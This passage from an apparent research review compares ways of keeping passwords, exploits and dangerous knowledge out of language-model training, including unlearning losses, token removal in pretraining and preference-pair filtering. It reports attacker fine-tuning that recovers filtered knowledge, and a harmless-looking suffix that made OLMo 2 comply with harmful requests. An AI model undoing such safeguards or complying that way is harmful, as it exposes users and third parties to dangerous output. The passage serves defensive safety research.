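$$\text{importance} = 0.7 \times \text{shift} + 0.3 \times \text{uncertainty}$$

The method rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 within each example, then trains only on the most important tokens or gives them more weight. Wu and Zhou report better forgetting and less damage than the whole-text versions of the same losses on three models. They say they concentrate the update on a few tokens intentionally, to strengthen the signal on each. For a password the model has never seen, the shift would be close to zero, because the model is guessing either way. But the model's uncertainty would be close to the maximum, so the password's letters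 could still rank among the most important tokens.

Zhai and colleagues' own method, PALU, acts on only the first few tokens of each sensitive span. It does not push the correct token down. It takes the highest-scoring candidates at each position, as ranked by the reference model, and pulls their scores towards one common value $c$:

$$L = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} (z_i - c)^2$$

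Here $z_i$ is a candidate's raw score and $K$ is the number of candidates. With PALU applied to 5% of the TOFU biographies, Llama-2-7B scored 0.62 on general ability. PALU's forgetting score, the p-value from a comparison with a retrained model, was 0.71, while NPO and TPO each scored 0.63.

The correct token does not appear in this formula. At the first letter of an unknown password, the model already gives the 26 letters similar scores, and flattening them further reveals nothing about which one is correct. At later letters, the context includes the password's earlier letters, so PALU's updates still depend partly on the secret. PALU should still leave much less of an unknown password in the weights than a loss that lowers the score of each correct letter.

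### Evidence from pretraining

The most detailed comparison of deletion and masking comes from pretraining. Rathi and Radford tested whether a developer can stop a model from acquiring a dangerous ability by filtering its data. Their models were too small to be dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to filter it out while keeping the closely related field of biology. A classifier marked medical tokens in a large collection of educational web pages. They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on four versions of the data: one unfiltered, one without the filtered documents, one with the loss masked on medical tokens, and one with those tokens replaced by a placeholder whose loss was also masked, which they call removal.

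They measured the effect of filtering by how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, this slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their scores in other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering.

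Filtering whole documents is imprecise because useful fragments appear in unrelated pages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from short quotations inside them. Removing every page with such a fragment would also remove far too much ordinary text.

They also simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the largest models on medical text until those models matched the unfiltered model. The table gives how much fine-tuning text each defence withstood, relative to RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations.

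| Defence | Fine-tuning text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much |
| Masking the loss on medical tokens | 3 times |
| Removing medical tokens | 13 times |

The effect of removal therefore lasted about four times as long as that of masking. This fits Rathi and Radford's expectation that a model may learn something from tokens it can still read.

Applying these results to preference data is an inference. The pretraining filter removed a whole field of knowledge, in text that ordinary training would have made more likely. Training on a rejected answer lowers its probability, in a model that has already finished pretraining, and the secret may be a single string. The ranking of removal above masking seems likely to carry over, because it depends on whether the model reads the tokens. The multiples seem unlikely to, since someone who wanted to fine-tune a deleted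 password back into a model would already need to have the password.

Filtering out whole documents has a longer record with dangerous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data without documents about biological threats. The strongest filter dropped every document flagged by a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining set, while a gentler version first had a classifier review some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology, more than ten times as much as defences added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking,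 a defence that scrambles the model's activations on harmful text.

That advantage is much larger than the 1.5-fold gain Rathi and Radford found for document filtering. The size of the benefit is still uncertain because the two teams filtered different subjects with different tools, and one measured success mostly by accuracy on test questions while the other used prediction loss.

#### Refusing without the knowledge

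A model might need to know what is dangerous to learn to refuse dangerous questions. Li, Chen and colleagues' 4chan experiment suggests that this holds for toxicity. Rathi and Radford tested the idea for medicine by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then testing both behaviors on new examples.

The model pretrained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model with masked loss refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents generalised badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

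Rathi and Radford suggest that a model with filtered tokens only has to tell text it trained on from text it did not. Toxicity is harder because toxic writing uses words that also occur in harmless text, so the model has to judge the context. They also found, as their explanation predicts, that the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one and discuss the other. For passwords, telling familiar text from unfamiliar text is good enough, since a developer wants a model to withhold all of them.

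### Filtering whole preference pairs

Sometimes the problem is the whole preference pair. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found an example in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its 378,341 preference pairs. The model refused harmful requests before DPO, but afterward the 7-billion-parameter version complied 7.6% of the time if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

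To find the cause, they ran both answers of each pair through the pre-DPO model and subtracted its average activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one, which gave the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They calculated a similar direction for the bad behaviour from 150 prompts that triggered it, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched it. The top-ranked pairs had harmful requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused, so DPO had been training the model against refusals. Nobody had planted these errors; other language models had written the answers and another had graded them.

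Xiao and Aranguri then changed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the start. Deleting them reduced harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%, while deleting 30,000 random pairs left the rate at 6.7%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, to 1.7%, but lowered the score on a mathematics test from 72.5 to about 68. Removing every pair that any of four source models had contributed to cut the rate by up to 85%. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for having a language model judge each pair, though the judge did better when only 3,000 pairs were deleted.

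Swapping moves the harmful answer into the rejected position, where DPO trains against it. That is reasonable for ordinary harmful advice (case A), but if the answer contained a working password, DPO would train against the password too. Deletion avoids this risk.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, propose auditing preference data before training. Their tool finds concepts that appear more often on one side of the preference pairs and shows them to the developer. They found that training on one widely used open dataset made a model easier to jailbreak. They also rewrote 5% of the data to teach Llama-3.1-8B traits such as formality or overconfidence, then tried four ways to stop the model from learning them. Filtering tokens was less reliable for broad traits than the other three methods, which changed the prompt, the activations or the reward. A tone spreads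 over a whole answer, so there is no particular span to remove.

### What cleaning misses and what it costs

Detecting the sensitive spans is the weakest part of the case for deletion. If a tool catches 99% of the passwords in a dataset the size of Roger's, about 26 of the 2,560 remain, and the model trains on them as if the developer had done nothing. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and they found that even a small increase in random errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything doubtful, which worked better in larger models but also lowered performance on everything else.

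Scoring the data with the pretrained model should catch a random password, but it will miss a secret the model has already memorized, because the model assigns that text a high probability. Flagging low-probability text therefore suits case B but fails in case A, where the information would be in the weights anyway.

The words around a span can reveal it. Suppose a rejected answer reads, "The door code is 1948, the year the World Health Organization was founded." Deleting the four digits leaves the secret in the data, because the rest of the sentence determines it. $I(D; S)$, from the formula at the start of this section, stays the same. A reviewer would notice this example, but *Connecting the Dots* suggests that the clues could also be spread over many documents, where no reviewer would see them together.

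Clean training data also does not stop a model from using a secret that it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a passage containing the answer, and the models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defenses they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Similarly, an assistant that has never trained on the database password can read it in the settings file and print it. Only training the assistant not to print passwords protects against that, so a developer would usually redact the password in a rejected answer and keep the rest of the answer.

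Deletion fails when the sensitive span is what the model is supposed to learn from. If two answers differ only in the span, removing it leaves identical texts, so the two halves of the DPO gradient cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. Hamdan and Yuret found that models learn most from plausible wrong answers, which suggests they would learn less from an answer with the mistake blanked out. Invented substitutes work for passwords but are harder to make for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers with false details, then trained on those papers in addition to filtering. This did not improve on filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on questions about biological threats. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

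Roger's bug is the hardest case because the code that reveals the exploit is also the behaviour to prevent. The developer could train against a published bug of the same type, which the model probably already knows, and accept that the model may still exploit the unpublished one until somebody fixes it.
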